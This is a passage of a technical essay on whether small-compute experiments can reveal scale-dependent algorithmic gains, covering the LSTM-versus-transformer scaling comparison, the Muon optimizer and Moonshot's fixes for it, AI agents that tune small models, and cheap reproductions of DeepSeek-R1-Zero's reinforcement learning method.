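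To compare the designs at several sizes, Gundlach and colleagues trained both on C4, a collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. For each design they tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs, and fitted a curve that gave the learning rate for every size. They estimated an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

to the best results at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP upward.

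| Design | Parameters | A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 1.6 to 20.5 million | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Older-style transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 1.6 to 29 million | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, but the LSTM's loss falls clearly more slowly as compute increases. To match the modern transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much at a loss of 4.4. The fitted curves give a gap of about 77 times at the amounts of compute typical of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

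The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which many university groups could afford. They ranked the designs correctly and showed that the gap was widening. But the team already knew which design had won, and nobody in 2017 had a reliable procedure for making this comparison.

Gundlach and colleagues identify a second improvement that grows with scale, the correction of the 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. The old and new rules give similar results in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the results diverge at larger scales. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the team uses for 2023, switching from the old rule to the new one gives a gain of 3.7. The team calculated this from the Chinchilla formula, assuming that companies followed the old rule. Some followed it only loosely. For example, Gopher had 280 billion parameters, but the paper's version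 of the rule would have given it about 800 billion.

Extending the curves to that same amount of compute, the team attributes a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to transformers sized by the old rule. Multiplying that by 3.7 for the corrected rule and 2.6 for everything else, including mixtures of experts, gives a total of about 3,360. Because gains multiply, the team compares their logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent improvements, the move to transformers and the corrected rule, account for 88 percent of the total.

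### Why one small test can miss a large gain

The small difference in exponents that can reverse a ranking also makes a gain change with compute. Suppose the reducible loss is aC^(−p) for the old method and bC^(−q) for the new one. Let C* be the compute the old method needs to match the new method's loss at compute C. Then

a(C*)^(−p) = bC^(−q)

C* = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p)

gain = C*/C = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

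If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every size, so one test is enough to measure it. If q is larger than p, the gain keeps growing. With the invented values p = 0.05 and q = 0.06, it grows as C^0.2. The table starts from a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP.

| Compute in FLOP | Gain from the new method | Its reducible loss compared with the old method's |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.44 | 4.2 percent higher |
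| 10^19 | 0.69 | 1.8 percent higher |
| 10^20 | 1.1 | 0.5 percent lower |
| 10^23 | 4.4 | 7 percent lower |
| 10^26 | 17 | 13 percent lower |

A researcher who tests the method only at 10^19 FLOP will reject it. At 10^20 the new method is ahead by half a percent, which could easily be due to chance or slightly better tuning. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms harm small models but would help large ones.

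Careful experiments on a scaling ladder could detect this, because the new method goes from 4.2 percent worse at 10^18 FLOP to 0.5 percent better at 10^20, a shift of nearly 5 percentage points. Small tests therefore have to compare how quickly each method improves with compute, as well as how well it performs at a given size. That takes careful tuning at each size but not a large run.

The slopes can also differ in the other direction, so that an advantage at small scale fades as compute grows. This happened with an optimizer called Muon. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a paper that reports a similar pattern for data filtering, which helped when compute was small but helped less as compute grew. With enough compute, it was best not to filter at all.

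With the measured exponents, q/p − 1 is about 0.39 for the modern transformer against the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. For the modern transformer against the older one, the figure is only about 0.045, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as no real difference. But even that would multiply the gain by about 2.5 between their largest runs and a run of 10^26 FLOP, so whether a slope difference is negligible depends on how far one extrapolates.

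### How far to trust the extrapolation

Training the largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the usual formula, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent in each direction, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The claim that the gain grows with scale looks fairly solid, but the figure of 3,360 is very rough.

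The LSTM exponent is the weakest part of the comparison. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but very little published work on LSTM scaling exists to check the other exponent against. Poor tuning has distorted scaling slopes before, and the team tuned only the learning rate at each size. They acknowledge that a thorough search over other settings might make the LSTM scale better.

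The LSTMs also had unusual proportions. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the largest LSTM's embedding table held 19.3 million parameters, about 94 percent of the model's total. The recurrent layer, which makes the model an LSTM, had only about a million. In the largest transformer, the embedding table held about 44 percent of the parameters. The team measured the compute of the whole model, so it did not repeat the counting error of 2020. But the LSTM curve is weak evidence of how a recurrent network with billions of parameters would have scaled. The team also tried two-layer LSTMs, which had higher losses at every size and a lower exponent.

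Matching the historical estimate would not prove much either, because the estimate is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that it may be about ten times too high. If so, their figure of 3,360 would already exceed the corrected estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which is probably their largest omission. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that better training text, including text written by other models, may account for most of the improvement. It points out that models became more capable over the preceding year with little growth in training compute, which algorithms that gain from scale cannot easily explain. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but those datasets lack the carefully processed text that companies now use.

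Mixtures of experts could shift the estimate in the opposite direction. The team gives them a constant gain of 2, taken from earlier papers. Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size are inconsistent. One estimate is 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other is higher, 20, with less compute, 10^20 FLOP.

### Where the large advances were first found

Some researchers conclude that only organizations with a lot of compute can find the most important algorithms. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, argues that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Josephson's group at the University of Chicago reviewed earlier work and tested several improvements in a model with 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention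 (a faster way of computing attention) together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. Josephson estimates from the literature that the transformer's gain is 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

The experiments do not support that conclusion very well. Of the methods that supposedly need large scale, they tested only multi-query attention, which did not improve training loss. But multi-query attention is meant to save memory when a finished model is in use. An ordinary transformer with 64 attention heads stores 64 sets of numbers in each layer for every token it has read, while multi-query attention stores one set that all the heads share. This cuts the stored data by a factor of 64, which can be calculated without an experiment. Small experiments are needed only to check whether sharing makes the model's predictions worse.

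Critics of the essay also said its history is wrong. They roughly estimated that the papers that introduced the transformer, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention used final runs of around 10^19 FLOP, and the ideas may have come from even smaller tests. They argued that a gain that increases with scale is no obstacle if researchers can predict the increase from small runs.

Independent figures support the critics on the transformer. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Training all the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, a third of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than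 OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

More recent innovations used much more compute. The paper that introduced grouped-query attention, a compromise between ordinary and multi-query attention, used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, and DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts used 1.2 × 10^23, about as much as a thousand of the 1-billion-parameter runs. Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute. These figures omit failed experiments and most later checks in larger models, so they understate how much compute the developers used. But a company with plenty of compute may use more than it needs, and DeepSeek might have reached the same design with smaller runs.

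The number of operations can also understate the hardware an experiment needs. Nine of the innovations, including several methods for dividing a model among many chips, used negligible compute. Researchers could test one of these methods in a few training steps, but they needed many chips to do it. One such method ran on hardware with a combined speed of about 480,000 trillion operations a second, equivalent to roughly 480 H100 chips.

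The famous cases may also make discovery look easier than it usually is. Researchers remember the transformer because its gain was large, and large gains are easy to notice in small tests. The LSTM experiments found almost an eightfold gain in models that could barely predict text. Most of the improvements that companies keep secret probably bring smaller gains. Josephson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and only occasionally 10x. The small tests in the invented example become unreliable at gains close to 1.2x.

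Sholto Douglas, a researcher who has worked on large models, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that researchers test an idea at increasing sizes but never know whether the trend will hold, and that some things that help small models hurt large ones. Companies therefore have to keep training big models to get information they cannot get otherwise. A team that does all its research at small scale may keep improving its results there while moving away from what works at large scale. Douglas gave no figures for how often this happens, but his account fits the reversal that Microsoft AI found in its data.

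Josephson gives a reasonable answer to the point about extrapolation. Companies may well predict large gains from "small" tests, but those tests can use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. A gain that is invisible at 10^19 FLOP may be obvious at 10^23, so a company could find such methods without constant frontier runs and still keep an advantage over a university group.

But that advantage may not last. Forethought argues that such improvements become easier to discover as compute grows, because the gain eventually becomes too large to overlook. Even a badly built transformer would outperform an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale. If so, a company could keep such a method to itself only until others could afford runs large enough to make its advantage clear.

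More experiments could settle part of the dispute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets to see how much each group discovers, and testing how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones. Ho and Whitfill concede that checking the result at the frontier would require a training run at that scale.

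### How companies measure their own progress

Scale dependence also affects what outsiders can conclude when a company reports rapid algorithmic progress, because the choice of reference method can completely change the measured rate. Suppose a company invents nothing new but trains larger and larger mixture-of-experts models. By the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues, its efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

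The issue matters in a debate about whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own software at an accelerating rate, with no increase in computing hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. One common model of it depends on a number, r, that they often estimate as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

The model predicts an explosion if r is high enough. But past efficiency growth includes gains that appeared only because companies kept increasing their training compute. Using the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought reports a total efficiency gain of 21,400 times between 2017 and 2025. With training compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the same curves give a gain of only 155 times.

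Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this lowers r but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better algorithms, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain for the year is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

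Part of this gain may come from the extra compute. To remove that part, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. In this example, the usual calculation overstates progress, but by much less than a comparison with an LSTM would, because compute has only tripled since the reference model.

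Davidson's example seems plausible given the measured exponents. Even if a year's new algorithms had as large a slope advantage as the transformer had over the LSTM, tripling the compute would inflate the gain by a factor of only about 1.5. Davidson acknowledges that the argument rests on a guess about how companies make the calculation. A company that measured against a reference several years old would get a much larger bias.

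Davidson therefore asks companies to publish the data needed to check. The corrected calculation requires the scaling curve of last year's algorithms and the performance of this year's algorithms at last year's scale. Without these figures, it is hard to interpret broad claims about progress, such as Kaplan's claim that algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Outsiders cannot produce the figures themselves because they have neither the company's algorithms nor the 10^25 FLOP needed to test them.

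## The Muon optimizer: found on small models, repaired on large ones

The experiments behind the original transformer used little compute, but so did nearly everyone's in 2017. The Muon optimizer is a more recent example of a method developed on small models. Keller Jordan and colleagues published it in 2024, after it had set records in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to train a model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot had to fix it several times as it moved to larger models, and researchers still disagree about how much of Muon's advantage remains at large scale.

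### What Muon does differently

Until recently, most developers of language models used the optimizer AdamW. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the size of a gradient hardly affects the size of the step. AdamW treats a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers.

But those weights form a matrix, which acts as a whole on the values passing through the layer. Any matrix M can be written as

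M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V describe a set of directions and Σ holds the strength of each direction, called its singular value. In a typical update, a few directions are much stronger than the rest, so training mostly changes the weights along those few. Muon makes all the strengths equal. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, the report on Moonshot's first Muon model, give the steps as

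M_t = μ × M_(t−1) + G_t

O_t = UVᵀ, where M_t = UΣVᵀ

W_t = W_(t−1) − η × O_t

Here G is the gradient, M is the momentum (a decaying sum of past gradients), μ is usually 0.95, η is the learning rate and W is the weight matrix. The second line, which is new, drops Σ. This sets every strength to 1, and mathematicians call it orthogonalizing the matrix.

Calculating U and V exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication. Each round changes every strength s to

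3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Two directions with strengths of 0.5 and 0.01, a fiftyfold difference, come out at about 0.77 and 0.70. That is accurate enough, since Liu and colleagues tried ten rounds and got a closer approximation but no better model. Muon trains only the weight matrices inside the network, and AdamW still trains the rest, including the embedding table and the output layer.

### From a speedrun to a trillion parameters

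In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. According to the software page *Muon optimizer*, Muon improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. Training a model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which is little enough for individuals to take part. The format also gives some protection against comparisons with weak baselines, because each new record has to beat code that other contestants have already worked hard to speed up.

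When Moonshot tried Muon on larger models and more text, the gains shrank. Liu and colleagues found that some weights and layer outputs kept growing, to sizes at which the number format used in training is less precise. The original Muon had no weight decay, a standard feature of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The team compared AdamW and Muon with and without weight decay on an 800-million-parameter model, using 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount. Muon without decay learned faster at first but lost its advantage later, and Muon with decay finished ahead of both. That run took about 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, as much as four of the 1-billion-parameter runs. The contest was unlikely to expose this fault because it rewards short runs.

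The second repair concerned the size of the updates. In an orthogonalized matrix with A rows and B columns, the squares of the entries add up to the smaller of A and B. Dividing by the number of entries, A × B, and taking the square root gives a typical entry of

1/√(the larger of A and B)

Large matrices therefore receive small updates, and matrices of different shapes in the same model learn at different speeds. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √(the matrix's larger dimension), which brings the typical entry to 0.2 for every shape. AdamW's updates are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so Muon could reuse a learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, now offers this rescaling as an option.

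With both repairs, Moonshot trained five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss. It then used roughly 10^23 FLOP to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. It also trained an otherwise identical model with AdamW for the first 1.2 trillion tokens. At that point, the Muon model scored 37.2 percent on HumanEval against 29.3 percent for the AdamW model, and 19.8 percent against 16.1 percent on a set of harder mathematics problems. The two were almost level on MMLU, and the AdamW model did better on one reasoning benchmark.

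*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for Moonshot's next model, describes a much larger mixture of experts, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a million times the compute needed to train a speedrun-sized model on 20 tokens per parameter.

### Attention scores that grow without limit

A new fault appeared before the Kimi K2 run, in a test model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. It affected attention, for which the model calculates two lists of numbers for each token, a query q and a key k. The score that decides how much token i draws on token j is

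score = (q_i · k_j)/√d

where d is the length of the lists. The model then converts the scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times its weight. In Moonshot's test run the largest scores soon passed 1,000. At that level a token may draw on only one other token and ignore the rest, and training can become unstable or collapse.

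Moonshot saw this more often with Muon than with AdamW. Moonshot hypothesizes that because Muon's updates are equally strong in every direction, they are more likely to line up with directions already strong in the weights and strengthen them further. The attention score multiplies the query weights by the key weights, which compounds the growth.

The usual remedy is to normalize the queries and keys. This does not work with Kimi K2's attention design, which saves memory by never building the full keys when the finished model is in use. Moonshot's alternative, QK-Clip, changes the weights themselves. Attention runs in several parallel units called heads, and after each training step the program checks the largest score in each head. If the largest score S is above 100, the program calculates γ = 100/S and multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. A head with a score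 of 400 has both sets of weights halved, which brings the score back to 100. (The parts of the keys that all heads share stay as they are, and the matching part of the query takes the whole factor γ.)

During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7 percent of the heads triggered clipping at least once. After that, the scores stayed below 100 without it, and the published loss curve shows no spikes over the whole run. Moonshot had already tested clipping on models with only 0.5 billion active parameters, using a stricter limit of 30, and found that it did no harm.

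### Whether a small model could have revealed the fault

Researchers knew about runaway attention scores before Muon existed. In 2023 a team at Google encountered them in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Later that year, in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues tested whether the problem required a large model. They trained small transformers at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and found the same growth in scores at the high end. As models got larger, the failure began at lower learning rates. In this respect, a small model at a high learning rate therefore behaves like a large model at an ordinary one.

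The remedy, normalizing queries and keys, also carried over, letting a model with 1.2 billion parameters train even at a learning rate of 0.3. The team also used a model with 2.4 million parameters to reproduce a second fault known from large runs, in which the scores a model converts into its final predictions drift far below zero.

Every run whose largest attention score passed 10,000 had failed, so they then fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models early in training. The curve predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass 10,000 at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained that model, and it failed with a score close to the predicted one.

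Wortsman and colleagues also made some progress on finding unknown faults, which is harder than forecasting known ones. Without a collapse to prompt them, they plotted other internal quantities against model size and noticed that gradients were shrinking toward 10^−8. AdamW adds a constant of that size to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once gradients become that small, the constant dominates the divisor and the updates shrink. Lowering the constant to 10^−15 improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3.

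Small experiments could therefore probably have revealed the fault Moonshot ran into. The method was almost two years old when Kimi K2 appeared, and training a 10-million-parameter model on Wortsman and colleagues' usual schedule takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute for a 1-billion-parameter run. Somebody would have had to train small models with Muon at high learning rates and record the attention scores. This is an inference, because the 2023 experiments used AdamW. They also focused on slow failures and left out sudden spikes in the loss. Moonshot itself found the problem in a medium-sized test, much smaller than the full run.

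### How large Muon's advantage is

Kimi K2 shows that Muon works in a very large model, but Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 with AdamW, so we can't measure how much compute Muon saved there. The best evidence on the savings comes from smaller models, and the results conflict.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives in models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed-up as a compute-equivalent gain over AdamW, counted in training tokens. The researchers tuned each optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. This tuning removed much of the reported progress. Many papers had used the same AdamW recipe as their baseline, and several had reported twofold gains over it from new optimizers. Correcting the recipe's learning rate alone made training up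 to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

No optimizer gained more than a factor of 1.4 over well-tuned AdamW. Muon and similar methods came close with the smallest models, but their advantage fell to a factor of about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If that were right, the speedrun would have found a method that helps only small models.

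Moonshot's figure of about 1.9 came from models of similar size. Moonshot searched for AdamW's best settings and reused them for Muon, which should have favored AdamW if anything, so a weak AdamW baseline is not an obvious explanation. Wen and colleagues object that Moonshot compared models partway through training, when rankings can still change. This objection applies to Moonlight and its twin, but not to the five smaller models.

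A better explanation is that these figures are sensitive to small differences in loss. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2 percent difference in loss can mean a 40 percent difference in estimated compute. On Moonshot's own curve for AdamW, the gap between a gain of 1.9 and one of 1.1 corresponds to a difference of only about 3 percent in loss. Slightly better or worse settings for either optimizer could account for much of that gap.

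Qiu and colleagues argue that the fading advantage is largely such an effect. They adjusted Muon's learning rate by a version of maximal update parametrization and made weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width. Muon then kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these adjustments the gain quickly disappeared. Wen and colleagues had used the same weight decay for Muon at every size, because that value had been good enough in their smaller models. At 1.2 billion parameters they took Muon's learning rate from a fitted formula. They ran a full search to check their formulas at that size only for AdamW.

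Weight decay matters this much because of normalization. Doubling all the weights in a normalized layer changes its output very little, so what counts is the angle through which each step turns the weight matrix. That angle is roughly the size of the step divided by the size of the weights. Let R be the size of the weights, u the size of an update before the learning rate η, and λ the weight decay. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, each step adds η²u² to R², while decay removes about 2ηλR². The two balance when

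R = u × √(η/2λ)

and the angle per step is then ηu/R = √(2ηλ). Weight decay therefore acts as a second learning rate, and a value that suits a small model can turn the weights of a large one too fast or too slowly.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, introduced Hyperball, which sets the angle directly by holding the size of each weight matrix and each update constant. Hyperball raised Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters from about 10 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. In models with 8 billion parameters trained on 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this is weaker evidence than the smaller comparison because the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reports that changing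 the learning rate schedule of ordinary Muon reproduces Hyperball's behavior, which again suggests that the missing advantage came from Muon's settings.

| Study | Parameters | Gain over AdamW | How the team set Muon's hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 399 million to 1.5 billion | about 1.9 | reused AdamW's, with rescaled updates |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million to 1.2 billion | about 1.4, falling to 1.1 | tuned on smaller models, then extrapolated |
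| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout | adjusted for width by formula |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1.3 | held the size of the weights fixed |

Even by Moonshot's curves, the gain may shrink with scale. The fitted loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.054 for AdamW and −0.052 for Muon, so it falls slightly faster with AdamW. By the formula for gains that change with scale, a gain of 1.9 at 1.5 billion parameters would shrink to about 1.2 in a run of 10^26 FLOP. But Moonshot rounded the exponents to three decimal places, and because of rounding alone, the gain in that run could be anywhere from none to about 1.5. Companies have still kept using Muon. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, and Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used an optimizer that, like Hyperball, fixes the size of most weight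 matrices.

The small experiments therefore identified a useful method but gave a poor estimate of its value at scale. The speedrun's separate optimizer contest, which counts training steps, still overstates Muon's advantage at scale. Wen and colleagues' 2026 paper lists 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,325 for tuned Muon, a ratio of 1.7, though the AdamW result comes from a single run.

### AI agents that search on small models

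A program can now run this kind of search without a human contestant. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a version in which the agent receives the training script and a resource limit and must find hyperparameters that beat a baseline. The paper's specially trained agents, built on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, consistently proposed better settings on the first attempt.

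Agents have improved quickly at this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked agents to reproduce each successive record of the NanoGPT speedrun. The reasoning models of early 2025 struggled to match the human speed-ups, even with a detailed description of the code changes. By March 2026, *AutoResearch-RL* reported that its agent had outperformed human experts at editing the training code of a small model on a single chip. The agent stopped unpromising runs early and kept finding improvements over a week of computing.

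The agents got these results on small models. An agent that lowers a small model's loss may have found a better algorithm or just a learning rate that suits only models that small, and the score would be the same in both cases. *AutoData* (2026) provides some direct evidence of transfer. Its agent took a few hundred steps to search for rules for selecting training text, testing each rule with a small GPT-2 model. The resulting rules beat human-designed ones and continued to work at several model sizes. But repetition in the data can reverse such rankings in much longer runs, as it apparently did at Microsoft.

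In a recent test of a Muon variant, most of its apparent advantage came from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed weakening Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls, so that each step shrinks the weights by λη²/η_max instead of λη, where η_max is the peak learning rate. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compared the two versions in 81 runs with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters. Once ordinary Muon was tuned equally carefully, only about 10 percent of the variant's original advantage remained at the smallest size, but that share rose to 13 and then 21 percent as the models grew. Repeating the tuning at three sizes revealed this trend, even though all three models were tiny. An agent that relied on the untuned comparison would have greatly overestimated the variant, and one that tuned only the smallest model might have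 dropped it.

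## Reasoning through reinforcement learning: cheap reproductions of an undisclosed method

The cases so far concern pretraining. Since 2024, companies have also put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. OpenAI was the first to show that this stage could teach a model to reason at length, but it kept its method secret. DeepSeek then published a method that worked, and small groups soon reproduced part of the result, in one case for about $30.

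### OpenAI's announcement

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12 percent.

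In its announcement, OpenAI credited reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and called the process highly data-efficient. It also showed that accuracy rose steadily with training compute and with the time the model spent on each problem, but it did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the scoring. OpenAI published a few examples of the model's reasoning and hid the rest from users, partly for competitive advantage. Outsiders had to guess how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer*, on the AI Alignment Forum, weighed four hypotheses.

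### The recipe DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released the paper *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025, and *Nature* published a version later that year. It describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. R1 went through further stages that made its answers more readable and improved its writing and general usefulness.

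Each training step for R1-Zero worked as follows:

1. The program picked 32 questions with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. It asked the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. It chose tokens partly at random, so the responses differed.
3. Fixed rules scored each response. For mathematics they compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming they ran the code on test cases. Responses also earned a reward for putting the reasoning in the right place.
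4. The program compared each response with the others to the same question. If r is the response's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, its advantage is A = (r − m)/s.
5. The program adjusted the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep training stable, it limited how much one update could change these probabilities and penalized the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself.

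If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and we count only the reward for correctness, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one response is correct, its advantage is about 3.9. If all are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that occasionally solves some of the problems.

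DeepSeek researchers had published this algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in early 2024, months before o1. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to estimate how well a partly written response will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

Over 10,400 training steps and about 5.3 million responses, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew longer and more often included checks and other approaches, although DeepSeek gave it no worked examples at this stage. The model rarely used "wait" when reconsidering its reasoning until after training step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, so a run a tenth as long would not have shown this change.

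The R1-Zero run took 101,000 H800 GPU-hours, which cost $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The rest of the work on R1 brought the total to $294,000. Neither figure includes pretraining the base model, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero at 3.75 percent of pretraining compute.

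DeepSeek's own early small experiments were misleading. It first tried a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. Their responses got longer but more repetitive. The company saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and a test at about 30 billion made it confident enough to train the full-size model.

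*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the method needs a sufficiently large base model. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also reports success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. An experiment with the right small model would have shown that the method worked, but a team that had tried only the first two small models DeepSeek used might have given up.

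### What the small reproductions recovered

The cheapest reproduction was TinyZero, by a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan. The team trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, the model learned to search for solutions and check them. This reproduced the central idea that rewarding correct answers alone can produce such behavior. But the test was narrow, and the base model already had the language and arithmetic it needed.

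Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, used GRPO to train ten open base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model trained on only about 8,000 school and competition problems, whose difficulty was matched to the model's ability. The table gives results in percent for seven of the models. The average covers six mathematics tests, and the AIME score is the average of 32 attempts.

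| Starting model | Average before | Average after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 0.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 8.6 | 24.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 0.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 27.2 |

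All ten models' average scores rose, so the method does not depend on DeepSeek's base model. But results on the AIME, the hardest test, varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are about the same size, and both scored almost zero on it before training. Afterward, Llama scored 0.2 percent and Qwen scored 15.6 percent.

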